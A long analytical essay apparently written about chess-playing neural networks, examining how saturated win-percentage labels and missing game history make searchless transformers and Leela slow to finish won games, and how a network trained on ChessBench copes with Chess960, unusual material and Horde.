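| +100 centipawns | 59.1 | 76th |
| +500 | 86.3 | 111th |
| +1,000 | 97.5 | 125th |
| +1,300 | 99.2 | 127th |
| +1,400 | 99.4 | 128th |
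| Mate in 20 | 100 | 128th |
| Mate in 1 | 100 | 128th |

Many moves share the top score, so the score no longer ranks them, a problem called saturation. Finer bins would barely help, because even with 256 bins the top one would begin at about +1,505 centipawns, and all mates would still score exactly 100%.

The trained network rarely produces an exact tie. The program calculates each move's expected percentage from the probabilities the network assigns to all 128 bins, so one winning move might score 99.5 and another 99.6. Nothing in training tied that difference to the distance from mate. It mostly reflects how much probability the network assigns to the top bin for each move. Short mates may be easier to recognise, in which case they would score higher on average, though not reliably.

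The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. Every move that allows a forced mate is labelled 0%, so a losing policy isn't trained to prefer the defence that holds out longest.

### A mate in three, passed over

Ruoss and colleagues show a position from a game between their 9-million-parameter model, playing White, and a human with a blitz rating of 2145. White can force mate in three with a knight check on h6, or in five with a knight check on d6. Both moves have the top label, and the model played the slower one.

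A mate in five still wins, so this choice alone did no damage, but the model may not follow it through. After the check on d6 and Black's reply, White has a mate in four. White may also have a move that starts a different mate in, say, six, and that move is labelled 100% too. The network has no record of the line it was following. If it now picks the slower mate, it is further from winning than it was a move earlier, although every move it played had a perfect label. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a critical forum post about the paper, gives the example of king and rook against a lone king, where the model can switch between winning lines without ever giving mate.

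Ruoss and colleagues call this play somewhat random. The program's choices are deterministic after the first five moves of a game, because it always takes the move with the highest score. But tiny differences between scores decide which move that is, and these differences shift from one position to the next. Engines that search avoid the problem by scoring a shorter mate above a longer one, so once they have found a forced mate, each move they play brings the end closer.

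Delay is risky because every extra move is another chance to make a mistake. If the chance of an error that throws away the win is p on each move, the chance of at least one in n extra moves is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.5%, that chance is 9.5% over 20 extra moves and 26% over 60. If p is 0.1%, it is only 6% over 60. Both values of p are assumptions, and the real one surely varies. An extra queen gives many ways to win, but one careless queen move can leave the opponent with no legal move while not in check, which is stalemate and a draw.

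The fifty-move rule also limits the delay, because a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The network's input includes a counter that shows when this draw is near, but its training data can have included few examples. *UniMaia* (2026), a paper on human-like chess policies, reports that 0.028% of games ended this way in a sample of Lichess games from March 2014. Only 27% ended in checkmate, while 37% ended in resignation and 33% on time. If the games behind ChessBench were similar, many of their won positions were never played out, so the dataset has few examples of the late stages of winning.

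### Repetition is a different fault

A policy with perfect mate labels could still draw a won game by repetition, because its input includes the pieces and the counters but not the earlier positions. A position can occur a third time only after at least eight half-moves without a capture or pawn move, so a lower count rules out a threefold repetition. A count of eight or more is consistent with either repetition or steady progress.

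Adding the earlier positions to the input would not be enough, because the labels do not depend on them either. Stockfish assessed each position on its own, so a move gets the same label whether it reaches a position for the first time or the third. For a network to learn the threefold repetition rule from labels, Stockfish would have to assess each position together with its game history.

It would also need enough examples of threefold repetition. *UniMaia* reports that 0.8% of games ended this way in its 2014 sample and 1.3% in its October 2022 sample. Lichess made the draw claim automatic by default in November 2022, so a program that repeats a won position there can lose half a point even if its opponent hasn't noticed the repetition.

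The two faults also combine. A policy that switches between winning lines is more likely to repeat a position, and if it can't detect the repetition, it has no basis for breaking the cycle.

### What the workarounds do, and which ratings include them

The repetition check sets a repeating move's win percentage to 50, but it looks only one move ahead. The policy can still enter a line in which the opponent can force the repetition, for example with an endless series of checks. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their bots cannot plan to avoid this.

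The program uses Stockfish to choose a move when the network's scores saturate. If the network scores all of its top five moves above 99% (about +1,248 centipawns), the program uses Stockfish to check that all five are that good. If they are, it plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. Stockfish distinguishes a mate in three from a mate in five, so this gives the policy a consistent plan.

The condition is strict. If only three moves win and the fourth-best is level, the program does not call Stockfish, and the network chooses among the three by itself. Ruoss and colleagues therefore claim to prevent only some of the failures. When the condition holds, Stockfish, which searches, chooses the moves, so the program as a whole is no longer search-free.

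The paper presents both workarounds as necessary for playing against humans and bots, which includes the Lichess games. The ratings of 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots therefore measure the network combined with the workarounds. The paper does not report how often the program used Stockfish, what the ratings would have been without it, or whether the internal tournament used the workarounds. The tournament's rating scale is set by giving the 270M transformer its Lichess rating against bots, so its tournament figure of 2299 is not a second measurement.

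### 2895 against humans, 2299 against bots

One of Ruoss and colleagues' three explanations for this 596-point gap is that many bots play on where a human would resign, which gives the transformer time to make mistakes. This is the only one of the three that concerns won games, and failure to finish them can account for only a small part of the gap.

Suppose the transformer would have been rated 2895 among bots, and fell to 2299 only because it failed to finish won games. By the Elo formula, a lead of 596 points predicts a score of 97%. To score only 50% against the same opponents, it would have to turn wins into draws in about 94% of its games, or into losses in 47%. Turning a win into a draw in one game out of ten would lower its rating by only about 35 points. The Stockfish call should also have saved some of those wins.

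Stockfish's results are better evidence that the two scales differ. The version that labelled the training data reached 2713 in games mostly against bots. That is 182 points below the transformer's rating among humans, yet Stockfish was far stronger than the transformer in the internal tournament. Fewer than 4.5% of the games behind the bot-pool ratings were against humans, so few games linked the two scales. The human rating is also based on only 174 games, and the one against bots on 228.

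Tactical mistakes also contribute. Masters traced most of the transformer's losses against bots to a single blunder, but they looked only at losses, and a botched win usually ends as a draw. Their analysis therefore doesn't measure how often the transformer failed to finish a won game. Counting the draws in which its win probability had once exceeded 99% would measure this.

The post *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* also doubted that a 2895 rating on Lichess meant grandmaster strength, partly because humans have to seek out a bot to play it, so its opponents are not a normal sample. The DeepMind researchers replied in the comments that the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against humans, which the critic accepted. Another commenter pointed out that extra time helps humans but not a player without search, so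 the result applies to blitz.

### An objective that has stopped ranking moves

The aimless moves in won positions don't count as outdated moves, which by definition require a change after training. They can look outdated because the policy keeps manoeuvring when it should be finishing the game. But when the 9M model chose the slower mate, the rules were the same as in training, and its training objective had never ranked any move, including the faster mate, above the one it chose.

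Choosing a slower mate doesn't lower the win percentage, so a tester has to count the moves to mate instead. Retraining distinguishes more clearly between an outdated preference and saturated labels, because it should remove the preference, but a network retrained on the same labels would play just as aimlessly, however many games it saw.

When several moves have the same label, a leftover preference may decide between them, such as a habit of keeping the king sheltered even when it is needed to help give mate. This is a guess, but a tester could check whether the policy's choices among equally labelled moves consistently lean one way.

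### Repairs

The simplest way to prevent repetition is to keep a list of earlier positions outside the network, as chess programs have long done. *Common bugs of Lichess bots*, an undated post by a Lichess user, recommends checking the list at every step of a search and scoring a position as drawn the first time it recurs, rather than at the third occurrence. A short search can then detect the draw in time to avoid it. Feeding the history to the network would let it learn to avoid repetitions several moves away, but would require new labels.

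A small search does not by itself fix either fault. In the post's examples, a Maia bot, whose network learned from human games, played without search and repeated positions in a completely won game. A version that searched ten positions per move did the same, as did a conventional program that searched a million positions per second and had a mate in one available. These are single games chosen to make a point, but they show that search doesn't detect repetitions unless it is programmed to.

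*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) provides more systematic evidence from SOLIS, a chess program trained on 5 million ChessBench positions. Its network turns each position into a list of numbers, arranged so that positions with similar win percentages lie close together. The program prefers moves that shift this list in the direction from lost positions to won ones. It searches three to five half-moves ahead and keeps only the best few moves at each step. With five half-moves, it exceeded 2500 Elo against rating-limited versions of Stockfish.

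Both faults remained when SOLIS searched a few half-moves ahead. In one game with a five-half-move search, it reached a winning endgame but allowed a draw by repetition. In another, with a three-half-move search, it had a pawn one step from becoming a queen. After Black lost its last rook on move 49, SOLIS could have promoted the pawn on any of its remaining 38 moves. Instead, it moved its rook and king back and forth, gave away a knight, and drew.

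Hamara and colleagues attribute the second draw to saturation, meaning that SOLIS does not distinguish a mate in one from a mate in twenty. Their training method probably made this worse. It treats two positions as similar if their win percentages differ by less than five points, so it groups anything above roughly +800 centipawns with checkmate. Searching a few moves ahead does not help if the resulting positions are also in that group.

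A small search helps only if it scores an actual checkmate above any estimate and a quick mate above a slow one. A mate in k moves takes 2k − 1 half-moves, so a five-half-move search finds a mate in three at most, but king and rook against king can take sixteen moves. For longer mates, the program needs another sign of progress. The Lichess post suggests a bonus for driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, which works in simple endings but requires a human to know what counts as progress.

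A network also needs examples of games being finished. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a training run that, to save computing time, left the late stages of very long games out of the main training data and searched them only lightly. The network then often failed to convert its advantages before the limit on game length. At the worst point, 27–32% of games hit that limit, and 36–38% of the training positions were labelled with a shallow search's estimate of the position where the game was cut off. Those unreliable labels made the network worse at finishing, which produced still more unfinished games. The proposed remedy is to resume full search of late positions, return them to the training data, and use a properly searched value for any game that is still cut off. More data can help here because the network lacked examples of late positions, but it would not help a network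 distinguish between two mates that have the same label.

Putting the distance to mate back into the labels would address saturation directly. The labels could use separate bins for mates of different lengths, or a second output could be trained to predict the number of moves left and used only when several candidate moves score near 100%. The second design keeps the ordinary scale unchanged and can also cover large advantages where Stockfish has not yet found a mate. The labels would be imperfect, because in 50 milliseconds Stockfish may find a mate in five moves but miss a mate in three. For endings with few pieces, tables that store the exact solution of every position could supply the correct distance.

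Hamara and colleagues leave both a preference for shorter wins and input that reflects rules such as repetition to future work. Ruoss and colleagues did not train on mate distances either. The closest practical counterpart to a preference for shorter wins is in Leela, whose developers added an output for the number of moves left and let the search use it.

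## Getting Leela's search to finish won games

Leela mostly avoids the repetition fault. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, its network receives the seven previous positions along with the current one, and its search by default scores a position as a draw when it occurs a second time. But Leela used to take a very long time to finish won games, because its search compares moves by value and nearly every move in a won position has the same value.

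### When every move has the same value

Like KataGo's, Leela's search chooses which move to visit by adding each move's average value so far to an exploration bonus. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, call these two terms Q and U. Q runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. U is proportional to P, the policy's probability for the move, and shrinks as the move gets more visits. KataGo's rule multiplies the bonus by 1.1, while Leela's multiplies it by a factor that starts at 1.75 and grows slowly with the number of visits. At the end of the search, Leela plays the move with the most visits.

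The value estimate Q normally corrects a mistaken policy prior P. In one endgame that Haque and colleagues examined, the policy gives 10.7% to a queen move that only draws and 9.7% to one that wins. The value network rates the winning move at 0.35 and the drawing move at 0.01, so the winning move takes the lead after a few visits.

Suppose White has two winning moves, and the network values both at 0.99. The policy gives 70% to an idle king move and 30% to a pawn advance that leads quickly to mate. Because the values are equal, the search keeps the two moves' bonuses level by dividing its visits in the ratio 70 to 30. After 800 visits, the king move has about 560 and the pawn advance about 240. A longer search would divide its visits in the same ratio.

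For the pawn advance to catch up within 800 visits, its value would have to be about 0.05 higher, which is impossible here because 0.99 is only 0.01 below a certain win. Leela treats checkmate as an exact result and passes it back to the preceding position, but this helps only if the search reaches the mate.

The problem then carries over into training, because the policy learns from the search's visit shares. When those shares are 70 to 30, the network is trained toward the preference it already had.

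### Shuffling, spare queens and the fifty-move limit

A user in the forum thread *Leela endgame training?* complains that a Leela network played aimlessly in an elementary queen ending and took as long as possible to win it. Another user replies that networks of that generation do win such endings, but only after shuffling their pieces until the fifty-move draw is close. This would happen if the network gave idle moves the same value as moves that make progress, until the limit was close enough for an idle move to risk a draw.

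A network can account for the fifty-move limit only if it has learned to use the move counter. In 2018, Leela Chess Zero's blog reported that the counter had been in the wrong place in the training data, so the networks had trained without it.

Needless promotions and sacrifices have the same explanation, since a spare queen adds almost nothing to a value of 0.99 and losing one may subtract almost nothing. The Lichess forum thread *lmao Leelas sense of humor to sacrifice 3 queens before checkmating* describes an extreme case. Such play can lose points as well as time. In *Endgame analysis*, a user warns that Leela's T60 networks sometimes fail to win a game when they have many ways to win it.

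Such accidents seem to have been uncommon. Dietrich Kappe, who trained a Leela network only on endgames, wrote in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020) that Leela's endgame results were quite good and only the aesthetics were not. Haque and colleagues provide firmer evidence. They tested a strong T60 network on every non-trivial position with three pieces and on many types of four-piece ending, and counted a mistake whenever a move changed the result under perfect play. Without search, the policy made no mistakes in 20,743 positions with king and queen against king, or in 24,692 with king and rook against king. With queen against rook, it made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.6 million positions, and a search of 400 visits reduced that number to 46.

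A move that keeps the win is correct by this measure, even if it takes White further from mate. Haque and colleagues do not say how often Leela's moves increase the distance to mate, or how often this would lead to a fifty-move draw.

### 62 moves against 134

The best-known figures on Leela's slow wins come from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a tournament among chess programs. Leela beat Stockfish 52.5–47.5 in the Season 17 final in April 2020. In *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler looked at seven pairs of games in which each program won with White. Stockfish took 62 moves on average to win, and Leela took 134. Three of Leela's wins lasted 173, 181 and 187 moves. The other four averaged about 99, so the three longest games do not explain the whole difference.

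Sadler attributes much of this slowness to style. In the sharp Sicilian openings, Stockfish used its active pieces to attack immediately. Leela tended to trade that activity for a better pawn structure, then improved its pieces until Stockfish's position collapsed. This takes longer even if every move has a purpose. Sadler had also played out similar endings on Leela's side against another engine, and came to think that a fair amount of the shuffling has some point.

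The averages also cover whole games, but saturation matters only once a position is won. In the 187-move game, Stockfish blundered late, when Sadler was not sure that Leela could find a way to proceed, so the moves before the blunder are probably not examples of failing to finish a won game.

Other games fit saturation better. In game 12, which is not among the seven pairs, Stockfish's own evaluation already put it more than five pawns behind when it broke up the position on move 87. Leela's manoeuvring until then seemed to Sadler to have achieved little except to use up its own time, and he thought it nearly spoiled the ending that followed. He also found Leela's technique in the 173-move win less than convincing.

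Style therefore probably explains most of the 72-move difference, and saturation some of the delay at the end. Separating the two effects would require counting moves only from the point where both programs rate the game as practically won. The seven pairs also exclude ten of Leela's wins in the match and five of Stockfish's.

### Relabelling games with endgame tablebases

Endgame tablebases hold the exact solution of every position with up to seven pieces. A program can consult them during a game, or its developers can use them to correct its training data.

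Leela's first use of endgame tablebases during games made some of its endings worse. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) explains that version 0.17 could look up whether a position was won, drawn or lost, but only immediately after a capture or a pawn move, and it could not look up how to make progress. With seven pieces on the board and a 99% chance of winning, Leela might give up material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won, because that counted as 100%. It then had to win the harder ending unaided, and fairly often drew or lost.

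The current program can also use tables that give the distance to the next capture or pawn move. An optional setting, off by default, restricts Leela to the winning moves with the shortest such distance. According to the documentation, this makes play faster but not necessarily optimal.

Relabelling uses the tablebases in training. Self-play normally labels every position with the game's final result, so a later blunder can cause a won ending to be labelled a draw. This happens regularly because self-play includes some deliberately random moves. According to Eric Bonneau's *Leela endgame training?*, once a game reached five pieces, training for Leela's third series of networks used the tablebase result instead of the game's actual result. Leela's relabelling program, the rescorer, later also corrected for blunders caused by the random moves.

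The same thread attributes the aimless play to relabelling, although the networks converted these endings better than earlier networks did at a comparable stage of training. A likely reason is that the old labels contained some information about difficulty. If self-play won one type of ending 99% of the time and another 90%, the network learned a higher value for the easier one. The tablebase labels both as certain wins. Relabelling makes the values more accurate but leaves fewer differences between won positions to guide the search.

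Kappe partly fixed the problem in his endgame network by giving 10% of the starting positions a random move counter between 0 and 99 half-moves, so that the network trained on many positions close to the fifty-move limit. Its evaluations of drawn endings moved towards zero, for instance from 2.5 to 0.2. This should help a network recognise when the limit is near, but it doesn't reward faster wins before then.

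### Predicting wins, draws and losses separately

AlphaZero's value output is a single number, in which a draw counts as half a win. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains how Leela's developers replaced this number with separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Leela has supported the three probabilities since version 0.21, released in February 2019, and all networks from July 2019 on produce them.

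In an example from near the start of a game, the output is 39.5% for a win, 32.4% for a draw and 28.1% for a loss, which gives an expected score of 55.7%. A position with an 11.4% chance of a win, an 88.6% chance of a draw and no chance of a loss has the same expected score.

The three probabilities let the search value a draw at something other than half a win. If the user counts draws as losses for White, a White move with a 99% chance of winning and a 1% chance of a draw has a value of 0.98 instead of 0.99. This doubles its distance from a certain win, so the search is more likely to avoid it. However, two certain wins still have the same value, even if one takes five moves and the other fifty. Leela already had the three-way output in the Season 17 final, where its wins took so long.

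### The moves-left head

Leela still lacked a measure of progress. Kappe wrote one by hand for an early version of Leela, adding a small bonus for material and pawn advances. He also mentions Scorpio, a program that switches to a conventional alpha-beta search when nine pieces remain. Leela's developers instead added another output to the network, the moves-left head.

Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced the moves-left head, which predicts how much longer the game will last. Haque and colleagues explain that it is trained on the number of half-moves that remained in the self-play game. That number depends on how long the players took to finish, which may be much longer than the shortest mate. If the training games contain a lot of shuffling, where pieces move back and forth without progress, the predictions will count those moves too.

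The search adds a third term to its selection rule, which becomes Q + U + M. For the side that is winning, and with the default factors, *Engine parameters* implies that

M = min(cap, slope × m) × (1.65 × |Q| − 0.65 × Q²)

where m is the number of half-moves by which the move should shorten the game, and Q in this formula is the value of the position before the move. The bracket is close to 1 when the win is nearly certain. A move that lengthens the game gets a penalty instead of a bonus. For the losing side the signs are reversed, so the search prefers the defence that holds out longest.

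As of April 2026, the default cap is 0.03. M applies only when the absolute value of Q exceeds 0.8, which corresponds to an expected score of 90% for the winning side. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* records that version 0.30 raised this threshold from 0 to 0.8 and made the bonus increase gradually above it. The documentation rounds the default slope to 0.00, but it can't be exactly zero, since M would then always be zero. Leela used a slope of 0.0027 in recent TCEC finals.

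In the earlier example, suppose the pawn advance shortens the game by ten half-moves and the king move doesn't change its length. The pawn advance then gets a bonus of about 0.027. With 800 visits, it needs a bonus of 0.05 to be chosen, so Leela still plays the king move, though the pawn advance gets about 40% of the visits instead of 30%. With 8,000 visits, a bonus of roughly 0.02 is enough, so Leela advances the pawn.

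Training could amplify this effect. If self-play also uses the bonus, the policy's target for the pawn advance rises from 30% to 40%. If the network learned that target exactly, its next 800-visit search would choose the advance by a small margin, and the following target would be higher again. When the developers released the feature, they hoped for a similar effect, with networks learning to avoid shuffling even when the search no longer used the bonus. A search-free policy can benefit from M only through training, because M is part of the search.

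### Settings and evidence

Leela Chess Zero's record of its TCEC settings shows how the bonus changed from one final to another:

| TCEC final | Cap | Threshold | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season 17 | no moves-left term | – | – |
| Season 18 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.007 |
| Seasons 19 and 20 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Season 21 | 0.02 | default | 0.002 |
| Seasons 24 to 26 | default | 0.8 | 0.0027 |

In Season 18, if the game was almost won, a large enough difference in predicted length could outweigh a difference of nearly 0.2 in value, or ten percentage points of expected score. A weaker bonus also applied in positions that were not yet won, where it could favour a quick finish over a better move. A user in the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length* suspected that the bonus biased Leela towards exchanges and simple positions. With a cap of 0.03 and a threshold of 0.8, the bonus can do little more than decide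 between moves of nearly equal value in positions already close to won.

The threshold should be higher still if Leela plays with contempt, a setting that makes it assume a weaker opponent. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) recommends 0.9 or 0.95 for extreme contempt settings.

There appears to be no published measurement of how the moves-left head affects Leela's rating or the length of its games. Brian Richardson wrote in *Lc0 Game Length* that it seemed to add no playing strength but tended to reduce the "trolling" for which Leela's endgames were known. Leela scored 52.5 out of 100 against Stockfish in TCEC Season 17 without the bonus and 46.5 in Season 18 with it, but Leela's network and Stockfish had both changed in between, so these results can't show what effect the bonus had.

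A direct test would be to play the same network from the same won positions with the bonus on and off, and count the moves to mate and the games drawn. The test should also vary the number of visits, because a bonus too small to change the move after 800 visits may be large enough after 8,000.

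## Positions and starting arrays the network never saw

Even when the rules and the goal stay the same, a policy can meet positions unlike any in its training. A preference that depended on the usual arrangement of pieces may then no longer be justified. Mészáros and colleagues tested this in the most detail, using a 270-million-parameter transformer they trained on ChessBench's best-move labels.

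About 2.5 million of the dataset's 528 million boards were removed before training. On these boards, a side had either more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both situations arise only through pawn promotion. A promoted queen that replaces a captured one creates neither situation, so the network still saw many ordinary promotions.

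Mészáros and colleagues left out the usual legality filter, so the network plays its most probable move even if it is illegal. They wanted to measure the ability to make legal moves on unfamiliar boards, which they call rule extrapolation, separately from the ability to make good ones, which they call strategy adaptation. They judged the moves by comparing them with Stockfish 17's choices at a search depth of 20.

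Most of the test sets contain 1,000 boards, but the Chess960 set contains all 959 starting positions other than the standard one. Chess960 requires bishops on opposite colours and a king between the rooks. Another set of shuffled starts ignores both requirements. The strangest boards are artificial positions in which Black has only a king and White has a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights.

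| Test set | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In its top three | In its top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary test boards | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
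| Other shuffled starts | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

### Legal moves

The network made four illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles. Each time, it moved a pinned piece, one that could not legally move because it was shielding its own king. The board had a pinned piece in 342 cases, so the network broke this rule in about 1% of them.

The illegal moves on the knights-and-rooks boards must have another cause. A lone black king cannot pin a piece or give check, so White can make an illegal move there only by moving a piece in a way that piece can't move, landing on one of its own pieces, or putting its king next to Black's. The boards are crowded with white pieces, and the network may fail to account for some of them.

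On the Chess960 starts, Mészáros and colleagues counted 851 pawn moves and 74 knight moves among the 959 first moves. The remaining 34 match the number of illegal moves implied by the 96.5% legality figure. Every pawn advance is legal at the start of a game, so these 34 moves probably involve pieces on the back rank. If the network chose a knight move from g1 when a bishop stood there, it would be repeating a move from standard chess. The published counts don't settle this, but anyone can check using the public network.

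The network learned to make legal moves mostly within the first million of its ten million training steps. In an example position, it first learned to move only its own side's pieces, then to find a legal move on familiar boards, and soon afterwards on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that it learned how pieces move in general rather than memorising what is legal on each kind of board.

### Reading the agreement figures

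Agreement with Stockfish is a fair measure of move quality on the puzzles, because Stockfish at depth 20 found the first move of the solution in 99.2% of the unfamiliar ones. The network's agreement was 2.8 points lower on unfamiliar puzzles than on ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 puzzles in each set. The network solved 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles to the end, compared with 58.8% of the ordinary ones. Extra material alone therefore seems to reduce the network's accuracy only slightly when there is a tactic to find, though in some puzzles the extra piece may play no part in the tactic.

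On ordinary boards, agreement is a much rougher measure. The stored labels come from an older version of Stockfish with less time, and Mészáros and colleagues found that Stockfish 17 chose the same move on only 63 of 100 boards. A network that reproduced its training labels perfectly would therefore score about 63%, and this one scored 56.3%. Agreement also varied with search depth. On the same 100 boards, the network matched Stockfish 42% of the time at depth 10, 57% at depth 20 and 53% at depth 30.

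Agreement falls to about 30% on boards with too many pieces of one type or same-coloured bishops. But these boards come mostly from late in the game, when a side with an extra queen may have many winning moves besides Stockfish's top choice. The figures for longer lists of moves also cover fewer boards. Only 543 of the 1,000 boards with too many pieces had at least ten legal moves, and the calculation excludes the rest. This explains why agreement hardly rises as the list gets longer. Measuring how much of the fall comes from unfamiliarity would require testing a network of the same design, trained on the unfiltered data, on the same boards. Mészáros and colleagues do not report this comparison.

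They describe the knights-and-rooks boards as the one case where strategy adaptation failed. Agreement with Stockfish there is close to chance. The network's move matched Stockfish's first choice 2.0% of the time and was among its top ten 13.8% of the time. A board with nine knights and three rooks has roughly 60 to 70 legal moves, so the corresponding rates for a random move would be about 1.5% and 15%.

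The network may have differed from Stockfish without playing badly, because White has an army against a bare king and most moves keep the win. Several moves may give mate equally fast, in which case matching Stockfish's choice is luck. White's main danger is stalemate, because the rooks restrict the black king. A better test would count how many of the network's moves cause stalemate, how many keep the win, and how far they leave White from mate.

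For less lopsided positions, a tester could measure the loss in win percentage. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* does this for language models, using the same positions under two sets of rules.

### First moves from shuffled starts

In the Chess960 starts, the network picks one of Stockfish's top ten moves 88.8% of the time, but this is almost no evidence of skill. White has at most 12 legal moves besides one-square pawn moves, which the network rarely plays. If Stockfish's top ten all came from those 12, a random choice among them would be in the top ten 83% of the time.

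The network's 22.7% agreement with Stockfish's first choice is more informative. Always advancing the d-pawn two squares would have matched Stockfish in 15.6% of the starts, and choosing moves at random with the network's overall frequencies, regardless of the array, would have matched in about 12%. So the network responds to where the pieces stand, but not strongly.

The network advanced the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 starts, whereas Stockfish did so in 267. In standard chess, the queen stands behind the d-pawn and protects it after it advances. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) shows that the queen is equally likely to start on any of the eight files. The queen therefore stands behind the d-pawn in only 119 of these 959 starts, but the network advanced that pawn two squares in 360, so in at least 241 of those the queen was not behind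 it.

This looks like an opening habit that has partly outlived its reason. Whether it does any harm is a separate question, because another piece may support the pawn, or the advance may be good anyway. Barthelemy provides a way to estimate the cost. He measured the gap Δ, in centipawns, between the best and second-best move over the first ten moves by each side, and converted it into a difficulty score in bits:

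S = log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/10))

A choice between two equally good moves counts as 1 bit, and a position with an obvious best move counts as almost 0. White's first ten moves total 4.97 bits on average, the same as if the best move beat the second best by 9 centipawns every time. On the Lichess curve, losing 9 centipawns from a level position lowers the win probability by 0.8 percentage points. The real gaps vary, since an opening mixes near-ties with forced recaptures, and the network's move may be worse than second best. Even so, missing Stockfish's first choice on move one probably does little harm in most of these starts.

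Stockfish's evaluations of these positions also change with search depth. At depth 10, it put White nearly six pawns ahead in one starting position, but at depth 30 it put White no more than 0.81 pawns ahead in any of them. Its first-choice move at depth 20 could therefore change with a longer search.

### Chess960 against engines and on Lichess

Full games are a harder test than single moves. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in two tournaments against the five weakest skill levels of Stockfish (0 to 4), which add noise to the search. Each pair of players played 100 games.

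| | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Network's score | 61% | 36% |
| Network's relative Elo | +88 | −110 |
| Average of the five Stockfish levels | −17 | +22 |
| Network's place among six | 3rd | 5th |

The ratings in each tournament average zero, so they can't be compared directly across tournaments. Relative to the average of the five Stockfish levels, the network fell 237 points, from 105 above in standard chess to 132 below in Chess960. In standard chess it finished above level 2, which other researchers have placed at 1570–1720 Elo, but in Chess960 it finished below level 1.

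On Lichess, the network's ratings were similar in both games, at 1550 in bullet (a very fast form of standard chess) and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that results against people and against Stockfish differ because Stockfish searches the same way from any start, while people rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns. If a shuffled start makes human opponents worse too, a network can play worse and still keep its rating.

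The Lichess figures are also hard to compare because the opponents differed. Humans were the opponents in 14% of the bullet games and 57% of the Chess960 games. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues had a much higher rating among humans than among bots, so the larger share of humans could hide a real decline in Chess960. The standard rating may also be too low, because the network easily allows draws by repetition, and 41% of the bullet games were drawn, compared with 14% of the Chess960 games.

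The network's Chess960 rating of 1571 is oddly low given its results. It scored 30% over 100 games against opponents with an average rating of 2041, which would suggest a strength of about 1890 if all of them had been rated 2041. The figures are compatible if the opponents ranged from weak to very strong, since losing to a far stronger player hardly lowers a rating. A rating from such a mixture is weak evidence of how well the network adapted.

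The tournaments used the same opponents in both games, so they are better evidence, and they suggest a real loss of strength. So does an earlier test, in which Ruoss and colleagues had their 9-million-parameter transformer play Chess960 against bots on Lichess. It reached a rating of 1539, compared with 2054 in standard blitz, and they concluded that the change was too great for their models to handle.

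Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game of the tournament, so the network's drop in strength can't have come from choosing unfamiliar first moves. It must have played worse in the later positions, where the effects of the shuffled starting array remained. The published results don't show whether it misjudged these positions in general or lost strength through particular habits.

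### Capturing every pawn in Horde

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and Black has the usual pieces. White still tries to give checkmate, but Black's goal changes to capturing everything White has. The network had never seen a board without a white king.

The network came last in a tournament against five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, with a relative Elo of −350. Mészáros and colleagues write that it won 31 of its 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, but their results table shows 205 losses and no draws as Black, which leaves 45 wins. The 76 wins are the total for both colours, which matches the overall score of 15%.

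The network won 18% of its games as Black and 12% as White. Black has the easier game. When the Fairy-Stockfish versions played each other, Black won 61% of the time, and the network gained no more from playing Black than these engines did. The paper treats the network's better result as Black as surprising because Black has the unfamiliar goal. Nearly half of the network's wins as Black, 21 of 45, came against the weakest version of Fairy-Stockfish.

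Mészáros and colleagues also say that the network, playing Black, learned that captures are advantageous. It can't have learned this from Horde, because it never trained on the game. Ordinary chess already rewards taking an undefended pawn, and in Horde each such capture also brings Black closer to winning, so the captures are not evidence that the network adapted to Horde's objective.

Positions where the old habit is wrong would be a better test. For example, a deep search with Fairy-Stockfish might show that the best move is to give up a rook to break through a wall of pawns, or to leave a free pawn alone to stop another from promoting. If the network follows its old habit, it should keep the rook and take the free pawn. A tester could also restore the ordinary goal by adding a white king in a safe corner. If the network makes the same captures with and without that king, it is probably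 not responding to the change of goal.

The network also did poorly on Lichess. Its Horde rating was 1178, higher than only 8.4% of players, although it had played just 50 games of that variant.

### What happened after an illegal move

On the single boards, an illegal move counts as a failure to match Stockfish. This has little effect on the results. Excluding illegal moves raises agreement on the Chess960 starts only from 22.7% to 23.6%.

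In full games, the effect could be much larger. The network's moves were legal 99.92% of the time in standard chess, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in Horde. If it makes 40 moves in a game and the errors are spread evenly, about 3% of standard games and 23% of Chess960 games would include at least one illegal move. The paper does not explain what happened after an illegal move. If the network lost the game at once, illegal moves alone could account for almost half of its fall from 61% to 36%.

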